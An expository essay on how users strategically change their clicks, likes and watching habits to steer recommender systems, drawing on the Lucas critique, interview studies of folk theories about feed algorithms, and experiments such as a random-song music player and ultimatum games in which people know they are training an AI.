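# How users adapt to systems that model them, and why fixed models of user preferences fail as a result

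## What it means for a system to model its users, and for users to respond

A recommender system is a program that picks which videos, songs, products or posts to show a person, based on what that person and others did before. Banks, employers and ride-hailing companies use similar programs to score applicants or assign work. All these programs predict how people will behave. Many of those people know that their behavior feeds the predictions, and some change it for that reason.

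A viewer scrolling through Instagram comes across a cat video she would enjoy. She scrolls past it because she suspects that one click will fill her feed with cats, and she likes many other kinds of video better. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and also reports what people said when asked whether they do this on their own accounts. One respondent reported liking songs without giving them a thumbs-up "because I don't want my feed filled with similar artists/videos". By ChatGPT's classification, roughly 47 percent of the answers described deliberate behavior of this kind.

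The system has a *user model*, a learned prediction of how she will respond to what it shows. It also has a *policy*, the rule for picking the next item from everything it has observed so far. When she scrolls past, the system updates the user model, her predicted interest in cats drops, and the policy selects fewer of them. This is roughly what she wanted, except that she does like cats and might have wanted to see one occasionally.

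Inferring from a skipped video that a viewer is less interested requires an assumption, because nobody at the company can observe enjoyment. The designer has to supply a *choice model*, which links what a user prefers at a given moment to what the user visibly does. Suppose the designer assumes that people click on nine in ten of the videos they would enjoy and one in ten of the others, and the system starts with even odds that this viewer likes cat videos. After she skips one cat video, Bayes' rule puts the chance that she likes them at 10 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is wrong because the choice model doesn't account for a person who skips what she enjoys.

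Real choice models are more refined than that, but they have the same basic structure. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers u and each item as a list of numbers x, so that the product u·x measures how much the item is worth to the user. The chance that the user chooses an item from the list on offer is then proportional to exp(β u·x), which economists call the conditional logit. The number β measures how consistently people pick what they value most. If two videos are worth 1 and 0 to a viewer, she picks the better one 73 percent of the time when β = 1 and 98 percent of the time when β = 4.

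A user's preferences also change over time, including in response to what the system shows. These changes are called *preference dynamics*. For example, a month of cat videos might make a viewer fond of them or sick of them. RecSim, a framework for simulating recommenders, keeps preference dynamics separate from the choice model. *Optimized Recommender Systems with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that whoever builds the simulation has to supply one component for how a user responds to an item and another for how the encounter changes the user.

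### The exogeneity assumption

The policy determines which items are on the list, but it doesn't appear in the conditional logit formula. The formula relies on the *exogeneity assumption* that, given the list, a user's choice depends only on the items and the user's preferences, not on the algorithm that chose the items.

Designers have good reasons to assume that users would behave the same way under any algorithm. One is that the assumption makes behavior easier to interpret. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023), which models the interaction between a user and a platform as a repeated game, gives the example of a skipped video on YouTube. If the viewer would have skipped the video whichever algorithm had recommended it, YouTube can attribute the skip to the video and adjust its recommendations accordingly. Without the assumption, the skip might reflect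 her opinion of the video or her guess about what the algorithm would do next, and YouTube can't tell which from the log.

The assumption also lets a company use old data to judge new ideas. In areas such as medicine and lending, trying out a new policy on people can harm them or lose a lot of money, as Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*. Analysts therefore use records from an older policy to estimate how well the new one would do, a method called off-policy evaluation. A simple version keeps the logged cases in which the old policy happened to do what the new one would have done, and averages their outcomes, giving more weight to the kinds of case that the old policy rarely produced. This works if people would have responded the same way under either policy. But when a bank changes its lending rule, customers may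 rearrange their finances to meet it, and the applicants then differ from the ones in the log. Vo and colleagues write that research on off-policy evaluation has largely overlooked this.

Papers rarely defend the assumption that users will react to a new system as they did to the old one, but *No data?* (Gardete and Santos, 2020) does. Gardete and Santos used the browsing records of 71,143 visitors to Shift.com, an online seller of used cars, to estimate how visitors react to the vehicles the site recommends. They then calculated which recommendations would earn the most, and found that expected profit would be 33 percent higher than under the site's own recommender. That figure depends on visitors reacting in the same way under the new system. They argue that visitors would have trouble noticing the change, and that even those who noticed would have little reason to game a small site where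 people often buy one car at most. They allow that users of Amazon or YouTube, who have long experience with those recommenders, might behave differently. They also note that researchers in marketing, economics and computer science use the assumption extensively.

This argument is reasonable for used cars, since the median visitor looked at only three pages and had little time to work out how the algorithm behaved. But the site's recommender ignored browsing history during the study period, so visitors who came back to a vehicle saw the same suggestions as before, and nobody in the data could have steered the recommender by clicking. The proposed system would react to clicks, which would give visitors a reason to steer it that the people in the data never had. This probably matters little on a site that people visit once or twice in their lives, but it could matter a great deal on one they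 open every day.

### Naive and strategic users

A *naive user* picks the response that is best right now and ignores how it will affect the system's later output. A *strategic user* chooses partly based on that expected effect. The word "strategic" doesn't imply bad faith. The viewer who skips the cat video is trying to get a feed she likes, which is presumably what Instagram wants too.

Cen and colleagues define the distinction formally in their 2024 paper. Let U(Z, B) be what the user gains by responding to item Z with behavior B, such as "watch for fifty seconds and click like". The naive user chooses the B that maximizes U(Z, B) for each item separately. The strategic user knows that later items depend on earlier responses, and so chooses a pattern of behavior that maximizes the expected total, U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + …, over all T rounds.

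Suppose that clicking on the cat video is worth 1 to a strategic viewer and skipping it is worth 0, with ten more videos to follow. She believes that a click will make all ten of them cat videos, worth 1 each, and that a skip will keep the feed mixed, worth 2 per video. Clicking is therefore worth 1 + 10 = 11 in total and skipping is worth 0 + 20 = 20, so she skips, while a naive user with the same tastes clicks. She would click too if this were the last video of the session.

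Her behavior also depends on how she thinks the system works. If she believes that it tracks dwell time (how long a user stays on an item), she may stop the video early. If she believes that it counts only likes and comments, she can watch to the end without liking or commenting. Her belief guides what she does even if it is wrong. A naive user behaves the same way whatever she believes about the algorithm and however many rounds are to come, so the exogeneity assumption holds for naive users but not strategic ones.

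The click rate on cat videos that a company sees in its logs depends on its own policy as well as on the viewer. The rate is her *best response* to the current policy as she understands it, meaning the action that serves her best given that policy and the effort of acting. Cen and colleagues describe how this could distort even a live test. When a platform tries a new algorithm, users may like the recommendations less but press the like button more often to steer the algorithm toward something else. The platform would see more likes and wrongly conclude that users prefer the new algorithm.

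### Three reasons why a user model goes out of date

Suppose clicks on cat videos fall by a third over a few months. Viewers may have tired of cats. Or the cat lovers may have left for another app, while the tastes of everyone who stayed are unchanged. Or the same viewers, with the same tastes, may have learned how clicks affect their feed and become careful about what they click.

Machine learning has standard names for two kinds of change in a system's users, and *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) applies them to content recommendation. *Covariate shift* is a change in the mix of users. A media outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract people with extreme views and drive off moderates. The moderates' departure can look like an improvement in the system's metrics, because the users who remain respond so well. *Concept shift* is a change in a given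 user's interests. For instance, exposure to a fake news story makes people rate it as more accurate later, and so presumably makes them more interested in such content.

The focus here is on users whose behavior changes while their tastes stay the same. This is easy to miss because it looks just like concept shift in a log, where both appear as the same person responding differently to the same kind of item. A designer who assumes a fixed choice model can only conclude that the user's preferences have changed. But the two cases need different fixes. If a user has tired of cats, the system should show her fewer of them. If she has only become wary of clicking, the system needs a better way to infer her preferences, or a policy that doesn't respond to a single click by showing her cats for a week.

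These changes also have different triggers. Tastes tend to change only after exposure, and a user base changes when people join or leave. Users can change tactics within minutes of reading a news story about how the algorithm works, even if the items, the user base and the policy stay the same. An experimenter can therefore isolate changes in tactics by varying what people believe about the system and holding everything else constant.

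### The Lucas critique

Economists faced this problem half a century ago. They were using large statistical models of the economy to compare government policies. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these comparisons were worthless. In such a model, next year's economy is a function F of this year's economy, the things the government controls (such as tax rates), random shocks, and a set of fixed numbers θ that economists estimate from past data. To evaluate a new tax policy, the economist enters the new tax rates, leaves θ unchanged, and reads off the result.

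Lucas objected to keeping θ fixed when policy changes. The values in θ summarize the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect to happen. Keeping θ fixed assumes that people expect the same future whatever the government does. If they don't, then "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models", and the old estimates do not describe the economy under the new policy.

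His investment example shows how large the error can get. Suppose a government offers firms a 10 percent tax credit for buying equipment, so a machine priced at 100 costs them 90. If the credit is permanent, machines will still cost 90 next year, the one a firm already owns will be worth correspondingly less, and the firm has no reason to hurry. If the credit is about to end, a firm that buys today will own something its competitors must soon pay 100 for, so it has a strong reason to buy now. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such tax changes by implicitly assuming that firms took each change to be permanent. But a credit meant to fight a recession is supposed to be temporary, so that firms buy sooner than they otherwise would.

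Lucas worked out that when the credit comes on, the amount of equipment that firms want to own jumps in proportion to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where r is the firm's annual cost of capital, δ is the share of its equipment that wears out each year, p is the chance that a credit now in force will still be there next year, and q is the chance that a credit now absent will appear next year. He took r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15. For a credit that almost never comes but then stays for good (q near 0, p near 1), the expression equals 0.29. For one that comes often and never lasts (q near 1, p near 0), it equals 1.99, about seven times as much. A credit that is typically off for five years and on for one gives a ratio of about 4.5. Lucas conceded that these ratios would probably shrink somewhat in a more realistic model, since he had let firms adjust fully within a year, but he still thought the true effect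 might be several times the standard estimate. The firms and the machines are the same in every one of these cases. Only p and q differ, and they matter because firms form expectations about them.

Lucas accepted that econometric models, which forecasters kept re-estimating, made good short-term predictions. He objected that this success gave no evidence about how the models would do under a policy that nobody had tried. Similarly, a recommender's user model can predict tomorrow's clicks very well under today's policy and still predict poorly what the same people would click under another one.

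Modeling how behavior changes over time may not be enough to keep a model valid when policy changes. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a book on machine learning, points out that the models Lucas criticized were already dynamic. His point was that a new policy may invalidate the evidence behind a model, even if the model is dynamic. The used-car study by Gardete and Santos is an example. Their model lets a shopper's behavior change with every page viewed and every recommendation seen, but the rule that governs these changes stays fixed when the recommender changes. Lucas's observation also appears in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), which deals with people who manipulate their behavior to suit a machine-learned decision rule.

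The analogy is imperfect because Lucas's firms know p and q, and a real firm can at least read the tax code, while most platforms tell users little about how their algorithms work. Users have to guess, so they may not react to a new policy they haven't noticed, and many may change their tactics because of a false rumor about the old one. This makes their response harder to predict than in Lucas's examples. Lucas warned that outsiders can predict people's responses only when both sides share a view of what the policy is. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them into their confidence.

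This also matters for systems whose designers are trying not to manipulate anyone. For example, Carroll and colleagues propose using a model trained on logs of earlier recommendation policies to forecast how a new recommender would shift people's preferences, then penalizing the recommender for shifts that look unwanted. If people adapt their behavior to the new recommender, the forecast may treat a change in strategy as a change in preferences, or miss a real change in preferences that the new strategy hides.

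## How users form beliefs about recommendation algorithms

The viewer who scrolls past a cat video is acting on a belief about how clicks affect what Instagram shows her, although the company has not told her what a click does. Researchers call an informal belief like this a *folk theory*, whether or not it is correct.

Cen and colleagues do not explain where users' beliefs about the algorithm come from. In their model, a user starts with a belief and keeps it through the last round. Other researchers have studied how people form these beliefs, mostly by interviewing small groups of social media users.

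### Finding out that there is an algorithm

People can form a theory about an algorithm only if they suspect it exists, and a decade ago many didn't. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to roughly match the US population in age, gender, race and income. They asked participants whether a friend's public posts were sure to appear in their News Feed, the list of friends' posts on Facebook's home page. Facebook's algorithm left many posts out, but 25 of the 40 believed their feed included every post. When they missed one, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

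The researchers then used FeedVis, a tool they had built, to show participants their own feeds next to a complete list of their friends' posts. Eleven of the 25 had noticed friends missing from their feeds and now discovered that the algorithm, not the friends, was the reason. Some had assumed that a friend never posted or had left Facebook. Others had thought that a friend was keeping posts from them because the two weren't close.

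Of the 15 who already knew about the algorithm, 12 had worked it out by noticing that some friends appeared far more often than others. One had more than 900 friends and felt that only about 30 of them ever showed up. Seven had reasoned that there must be a filter, because their friends posted more than anyone could read. Only three had heard about it from other people or the news.

Those who knew about the algorithm also visited Facebook more often, about 27 times a day on average against 7 for the rest. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, since Facebook tells page managers how many people each post reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people need to engage actively with a feed to discover the algorithm. This is convincing for the page managers, but the others may have engaged more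 actively because they already knew. Everyone who knew had adjusted the feed's settings, for example, and people who know about a filter have more reason to adjust it.

### From a surprise to a habit

Once people suspect that a platform uses an algorithm, they start guessing how it works. In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 in and around a Midwestern university about the platform each person posted on most, which was Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. Participants also arranged cards labelled with factors such as likes or location to show how they thought the platform determined who would see their posts.

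Users often start guessing how an algorithm works when it shows them something unexpected. One participant's brother liked pictures of cats and couldn't understand why Instagram also kept showing him professional wrestling. The participant guessed that the brother had once liked a post with the wrestler John Cena in it. Users also guess from the buttons on the screen and from how the company makes money. One had seen a Facebook button for getting rid of a type of content, and concluded that the algorithm must give content a lot of weight. Another thought Instagram would put celebrities' posts at the top because they bring in money.

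Some people then test their guesses. An exchange student from Singapore rejected the idea that Instagram favors people nearby, because posts by friends in the United States ranked no higher than those by friends at home. A student from India wanted friends back home to see photos of life in America, but the photos got little attention. While searching Instagram for a soccer tournament, the student noticed that the results seemed to depend on hashtags, and began adding them. The photos did better, and the student concluded that hashtags mainly determined how widely Instagram distributed a post.

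This was a weak test, because nobody knows how the same photos would have done without hashtags. Tests on one's own feed can also mislead, because people tend to try something when the feed is at its worst. Suppose wedding videos normally make up 5 percent of a viewer's feed, but the share drifts and reaches 30 percent in a bad week. She starts swiping past them as fast as she can, and two weeks later the share is back near 5 percent. It would have fallen anyway, but she now believes that fast swiping works. Users never test some of their other theories. A viewer who avoids every cat video because she thinks one click would fill her feed with them can't find out whether she is right.

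Friends and the media also supply or confirm users' theories. Half of the participants in the 2018 interviews combined such outside information with their own observations. One had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected the Facebook feed, and became sure when a boyfriend, who had read it on Reddit, said the same thing. Another participant tagged friends freely on Facebook until one of them phoned to complain and explained the privacy settings. After that, the participant tagged less and restricted who could see each post.

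DeVito and colleagues found that everyone who relied only on their own observations scored above average on a measure of web skills, and everyone who relied only on outside information scored below average. The second result is based on at most three people, since 25 of the 28 participants drew on their own observations.

To test how firmly participants held their theories, the interviewers gave them extra cards listing factors from earlier studies and asked them to revise their arrangement. The researchers judged that 17 of the 28 participants had flexible theories, and one of those 17 tripled the number of factors in theirs. Eight kept their original theories, which they had mostly built from their own observations. Some participants may have made changes out of politeness to the interviewer. Still, if most people are this unsure, a single conversation or news story could change how they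 use a platform.

### How a theory picks the action

*First I "like" it, then I hide it* (Eslami et al., 2016) describes ten folk theories from people who tried FeedVis. One theory was that the more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see. Another was that posts with a photo or video reach fewer people. Some participants thought Facebook picked posts at random, and others thought it was all-seeing and beyond understanding.

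Most of these theories don't suggest anything a user could do to change the feed. Quartz reported in *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* that when researchers asked participants how they would change their own feeds, the participants used only two of the ten theories, the one about interacting with friends and the one that the feed depends on Facebook's settings. Eight of the 40 participants couldn't think of any way to change their feeds. A folk theory therefore affects a platform's data only if it suggests something the user can do, and someone who believes that the feed is random has no reason to click differently.

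The title of the 2016 paper comes from a participant who would "like" a post and then hide it to stop hearing about the subject. A choice model that treats likes as signs of enjoyment and hides as signs of dislike has no good way to interpret both on the same post.

Learning about the algorithm can lead people to change their behavior in opposite ways. Two to six months after the 2015 interviews, Eslami and colleagues emailed their participants, and 30 replied. Of these, 21 said they had started trying to influence what they saw on Facebook. Some gave fewer likes because they expected each one to affect their feed. Others gave more likes or visited a friend's page to keep seeing that friend's posts. If such changes cancel out, the total number of likes can stay the same while the meaning of a like changes for each of these users. This evidence is fairly weak because the study had no comparison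 group and relied on self-reports. The email also gave "I 'like' more posts now" as an example of a possible change, which may have suggested the idea to some participants.

People can also keep their behavior out of the user model. In the survey by Cen and colleagues, several respondents described using their browser's incognito mode, or keeping separate accounts for different moods. The platform models a person with three accounts as three people, each with narrower tastes than hers. If she watches her guilty pleasures in incognito mode, they are missing from her record.

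In *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, Vera and Ghosh (2025) studied how TikTok users try to get rid of videos they don't want. They interviewed 14 current and former users between December 2022 and February 2023. Many of the users' theories about why they got these videos involved accidents. One man blamed a run of videos about antibiotics on a friend who had borrowed his phone to search for a health problem. Others thought TikTok had counted them as interested because they had put the phone down while a video kept replaying.

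Nine of the 14 users swiped away unwanted videos as quickly as possible because they believed that TikTok measured how long they watched. Four commented on or searched for things they wanted more of, hoping this would push the unwanted videos out.

The theory behind the fast swiping is at least partly right. Vera and Ghosh cite an experiment by Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman, who ran automated accounts on TikTok and compared their feeds. The accounts a user followed, the videos they liked and the rate at which they watched videos influenced the feed most.

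### Why wrong theories matter as much as right ones

Suppose Ana and Ben have identical tastes. An app shows them the same ten videos, and they enjoy the same four. Ana believes the app bases its recommendations on likes, so she presses like on the four and lets the other six run while she makes coffee. Ben believes it uses watch time, so he watches the four to the end, swipes the rest away within a second and never presses like.

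Suppose Ana thinks a video app learns from likes, so she likes the videos she enjoys but lets every video play to the end. Ben thinks it learns from watch time, so he skips videos he doesn't enjoy and never presses like. If the app learns from likes, it will infer that Ben enjoys nothing, and if it learns from watch time, it will infer that Ana enjoys everything. Each acts on their own belief about the algorithm, even though one of them must be wrong. In an experiment with a custom music player, Cen and colleagues found similar differences in behavior between listeners who had read different descriptions of the same algorithm.

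Eslami and colleagues mention some teenagers who believed that Facebook ranked posts with commercial keywords higher, and who added product names to their posts so that more people would see them. Anyone who used those posts to measure interest in the products would have overestimated it, whether or not Facebook ranked posts that way.

A theory can also be useful without being true. Quartz recounts a 1986 study by Willett Kempton of how people think their home thermostats work. Some treated the thermostat as a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a temperature, which is close to the truth. Others treated it like a tap that lets in more heat the further you turn it. In some cases, the people with the tap theory used less energy. The student with the hashtags is in a similar position. The photos are reaching the right people, so the student has little reason to look for a better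 theory. A wrong belief can last in this way and keep affecting the data.

### Theories about an algorithm that didn't exist

People can even have theories about an algorithm that isn't in use. In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would soon rank tweets by relevance to each user instead of showing them in the order people posted them. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. Twitter didn't make this change as described, although it did add some small features to promote relevant tweets.

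For *Algorithms ruin everything* (2017), DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz collected 102,827 English-language tweets from the protest. They and their assistants classified 10,050 of these by hand and trained a program to classify the rest. In the hand-classified set, 68 percent were negative and less than 1 percent (77 tweets) were positive. About 23 percent expressed some theory of what the algorithm would do.

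Most of these theories were vague. People tweeted that the algorithm would ruin Twitter, replace the timeline they knew, or make the site like Facebook. Only about 31 percent of the theories included a criterion the algorithm might use, such as a tweet's popularity, its relevance to the user, or the company's own interests. People with more specific theories tended to make more specific complaints. DeVito and colleagues can't say which came first, since people may have formed a theory to justify a complaint they already had.

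People's theories in interviews are much more detailed than this. That is partly because tweets were very short in 2016, but an interviewer who keeps asking "why?" may also get people to work out a theory on the spot. DeVito and colleagues suggest that the tweets may be closer to the beliefs people act on. If so, interviews make users look more sophisticated than they are when scrolling through a feed. However, the people who posted the tweets had chosen to join a protest and may not be typical of Twitter's users. The tweets also don't show whether anyone went on to use Twitter differently.

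Studies much larger than the small interview studies have also found folk theories. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected the metaphors that 3,375 people used for Facebook's News Feed and Twitter, then statistically grouped the metaphors into underlying theories in two further studies with 1,547 and 1,597 people. Samples of this size can show which beliefs are common, but a person's metaphor for the News Feed is weak evidence of what they will click on.

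### When the controls don't seem to work

TikTok gives users several ways to reject content, including a "Not Interested" button, a keyword filter and the option to block an account. The people Vera and Ghosh interviewed had little success with any of them. One participant, tired of wedding videos, filtered out seven words, including "bride" and "engagement". Videos with those words disappeared, but wedding videos with other hashtags kept coming. The same participant said a single search had shaped the feed for five weeks. Another found blocking creators pointless because the next video of the same kind would come from someone else.

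Vera and Ghosh use the term *algorithmic persistence* for users' perception that the algorithm keeps delivering unwanted content however hard they resist it. Their interviews can't show how often this happens. They recruited people by asking what content they consistently tried to avoid, so anyone who had solved the problem by pressing "Not Interested" once had little reason to sign up. Only two of the 14 participants had used that button, and they said it was hard to find.

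Most participants relied on fast swiping to object to a recommendation. But everyone on TikTok swipes to get to the next video, so the system has to distinguish objections from ordinary impatience. Its failure to do so may partly explain why the control seems broken.

An audit with automated accounts could separate these explanations. An auditor would set up pairs of accounts with the same history of watching, say, wedding videos. One account in each pair would press "Not Interested" on every wedding video and the other would never press it. The difference between their feeds a few weeks later would be the effect of the button, measured without relying on anyone's memory. If feeds drift back to normal by themselves, both accounts would drift, so the auditor wouldn't mistake the drift for an effect of the button. Vera and Ghosh suggest using automated accounts in a similar way to check whether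 algorithmic persistence is real.

Other TikTok users have complained that the feed reacts too much. For *How to Tame "Your" Algorithm*, Simpson, Hamann and Semaan (2022) interviewed 16 LGBTQ+ users about how they made the app part of their daily lives, and found that they enjoyed it but never felt fully in control of it. According to a University of Colorado Boulder article, *CMCI researchers dive into 'dual experience' of LGBTQ users on TikTok*, they felt that one unusual click, or a few extra seconds on the wrong video, could change their feed significantly, and they could never use the app without thinking about the algorithm. They also had more at stake than users who are just bored by their recommendations. One Indigenous woman enjoyed watching people from tribal communities, but following them also brought her videos of outsiders appropriating her culture.

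These complaints are consistent if the feed responds quickly to signs of interest and slowly to signs of disinterest. Vera and Ghosh's participants describe roughly this, saying that a single search changed their feed at once but weeks of swiping changed nothing. If TikTok works this way, users have good reason to be careful before they click, because a mistake is hard to undo. The viewer who skips a cat video she would enjoy may be making her best choice. But both groups of interviewees were small, and people probably remember the one search that changed their feed better than the many that didn't.

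Some people conclude that nothing they do will change their recommendations. One of Vera and Ghosh's participants deleted their account after failing to get rid of videos about perfect lifestyles. Vera and Ghosh think such experiences may lead users to see the feed as deliberately resistant to them. A platform can see when someone leaves, but a user who stays and gives up on the controls is harder to spot, because she stops sending complaints and looks satisfied in the log.

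## Experiments on whether users change their behavior

Social media users say in interviews that they change what they click to influence their feeds, but they may be misremembering or exaggerating. Experiments can show what people actually do.

### A music player with random songs

Cen and colleagues built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking, skipping and restarting songs, and recruited 750 people online to use it for two five-minute sessions. They excluded 28 people who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behavior was extremely unusual, which left 657. About 70 percent of these people used Spotify or a similar service at least a few times a week.

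At the start, the researchers told a random half of the participants that the study was testing an algorithm that would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music the general population likes. Only the people who expected recommendations had something to gain from teaching the algorithm their tastes.

For the first session, the researchers asked everyone to use the player as they would use Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, they randomly divided the participants again, this time into three groups. One group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another read that it would give more weight to dwell time, and the third got no new information.

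None of these messages affected the music. The player picked songs at random from the top songs in 16 genres, whatever the listener did, so the groups heard equally good music on average. Any systematic difference in their behavior must have come from what they had read. On a real platform, someone who gives more likes soon hears different songs, which makes it hard to separate the effect of her beliefs from the effect of the songs.

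A naive user would behave the same way whichever of the six combinations of messages they received. According to the theory that Cen, Ilyas and Mądry proposed in 2023, a strategic user would respond both to the promise of recommendations and to the description of the algorithm.

### What the listeners did

Participants who had read that likes and dislikes mattered rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 for those who had read that dwell time mattered. With each person's behavior in the first session taken into account, the message about likes increased the number of songs rated by 2.9 relative to getting no new information, and the message about dwell time reduced it by 3.0.

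Likes dropped even though the message about dwell time didn't mention them. Cen and colleagues infer that people already believed music apps learn from likes, and pressed the buttons less once they thought dwell time mattered more.

The promise of recommendations also had a large effect. People who expected them rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and clicked the player's other controls, such as pause, 6.9 more times. They also spent less time on each song. They seem to have rushed through the music to give the algorithm more to learn from, even though this meant hearing less of the songs they enjoyed.

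The table gives the average number of extra actions per person among those who expected recommendations, with separate figures by age and by how often people used services like Spotify.

| | Everyone | Under 35 | Over 35 | Frequent users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Skips within 5 seconds | 3.0 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Other clicks | 6.9 | 2.7 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 0.1 |

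Cen and colleagues expected younger people to be more strategic, but older people responded too, mostly by rating songs and using the other controls instead of skipping. Frequent users responded more than infrequent users, who have less to gain from good recommendations. These comparisons are rough, since only two differences were statistically significant, the difference in skips between age groups and the difference in ratings between frequent and infrequent users.

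In a survey afterwards, 53 percent of participants said they had "probably" or "definitely" changed their behavior from one session to the next. Compared with people who got no new information, the share was 23 percentage points higher among those who had read about likes and 16 points higher among those who had read about dwell time. But some people who got no new information and weren't promised recommendations also reported a change, perhaps because they were getting used to the player.

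One participant said they gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they loved the band and wanted to hear more punk. A designer who took the thumbs-up to mean that the participant enjoyed the song would be mistaken, but would still have roughly the right idea of what to play next.

### Were they just trying to please the researchers?

A participant who reads that an algorithm uses likes may take this as a hint that the researchers want more likes. Psychologists call this a *demand effect*. Cen and colleagues argue that it can't explain their results.

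The researchers' best argument is that people who expected recommendations used the player much more, including controls that the instructions never mentioned. Each participant read only one account of the study's purpose, which gave no clue about how the algorithm worked, so it would have been hard to guess what the researchers were hoping for. This makes a demand effect unlikely, but it doesn't prove that people were steering the algorithm. Someone who thinks she is testing a new product may pay more attention, and try more buttons, than someone who thinks she is helping with a survey of popular taste.

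Cen and colleagues also point out that the messages changed behavior not mentioned in them. This is true of the drop in likes among people who had read about dwell time. They also say that people who had read about likes significantly changed how much their dwell time varied from song to song, but this difference was not significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons (p = 0.06).

Their remaining argument is that a demand effect would be unlikely to make younger people skip songs and older people press buttons. This argument is weaker, because people of different ages may also try to be helpful in different ways.

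### Planning ahead or just responding to the message

Cen and colleagues found no significant evidence that the messages about likes and dwell time affected participants who expected recommendations more than others. Such a difference would be expected if participants were steering the algorithm toward songs they wanted to hear. The messages also changed the behavior of participants who thought they were helping to measure popular taste.

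Cen and colleagues call this result surprising. They suggest that people who want good recommendations rely on their belief that likes matter most, whatever the message says. The experiment may also have been too small, since showing that one treatment strengthens another takes more data than showing that each has an effect. Or perhaps people want an algorithm to understand them even when they don't benefit. Under each explanation, people's beliefs about the algorithm affect the data, so the exogeneity assumption fails. But a listener who only wants to be understood isn't planning for her later recommendations, so a model of strategic users might predict her behavior badly.

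The results for dwell time are also weaker than those for likes. A strategic listener who thinks dwell time matters should linger on songs she likes and rush through the rest, which would make her dwell time vary more. Dwell time varied more among people who had read the message about it, but again the difference wasn't significant after correction. It varied less among people who expected recommendations, because they were skipping through everything. This experiment is therefore much better evidence that people manipulate likes than that they manipulate watch time, as TikTok users try to do when they swipe quickly past unwanted videos.

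Finally, participants had no chance to find out whether their tactics improved what they heard. They read how the algorithm worked and listened to random songs for ten minutes. On a real app, a listener who gives more likes hears the results over weeks. She may drop the tactic if it fails or rely on it more if it works, so the effect could be smaller or larger than in the experiment. Cen and colleagues suspect that strategic behavior is more common on apps like TikTok, where users are more aware of the algorithm.

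### People who know they are training an AI

Another group of experiments used the ultimatum game to test whether people change their behavior when they know an AI will learn from it. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low offers because they find them unfair.

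In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from other people, with offers ranging from $1 to $6. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session with higher stakes. This group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the 103 participants who heard nothing about training. The test statistics imply a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. The two groups did not differ on offers of $4 or more, and participants treated the AI's offers much like those from other people.

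Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether players were turning down unfair offers to teach the AI to make them better ones later. They added a third group, whose choices would train an AI that only other people would face. This group had nothing to gain from the training, but it rejected unfair offers about as often as people who were training an AI for themselves. Both groups rejected them more often than the control group, by roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation.

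The formula for a strategic user includes only what she herself gains in later rounds. So it doesn't predict that she would give up money to improve an AI she will never encounter, unless she also cares about how the AI treats other people.

Participants had little money at stake. They received 5 percent of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round came up, and less than a cent on average. People training an AI also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder about the training in every round, while the control group didn't. Some of the people training an AI may have rejected low offers because they felt watched. Researchers could test this with a control group that sees the webcam picture without any mention of AI.

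In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found the same shift in five experiments. They then invited participants to play again and told them their choices would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one before kept up their new behavior, which the researchers think had become a habit.

A purely strategic user would have stopped at that point, since she no longer had anything to teach. Kool raised a similar doubt in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), a Washington University in St. Louis article about the study. He said the participants, about 200 to 300 in each experiment, "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and might just be following their natural tendency to reject unfair offers. If such habits also form on real platforms, a company that turns off personalization for some users can't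 assume those users will go back to behaving naively.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested this doubt in three later experiments that reversed the incentive. They told some participants that they were training an AI to respond to proposals, including ones they might make in a later session. A player who planned ahead would accept low offers, because this would earn her money now and teach the AI to accept low offers from her later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI relied more on intuition than on deliberate planning.

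These results suggest that people act differently when they know about the training, but often in ways that the theory of strategic users doesn't predict. In the cat video case, the viewer has a specific idea of what a click will do to her own feed, whereas people in the ultimatum game had to guess how the AI would use their choices.

The effect may also depend on whether people read the notice. In *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman, Ho and Kool let some participants choose whether their data would train an AI and whether to read how the AI would use it. Most agreed, but most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, short and detailed notices led to similar reading times and similar changes in behavior.

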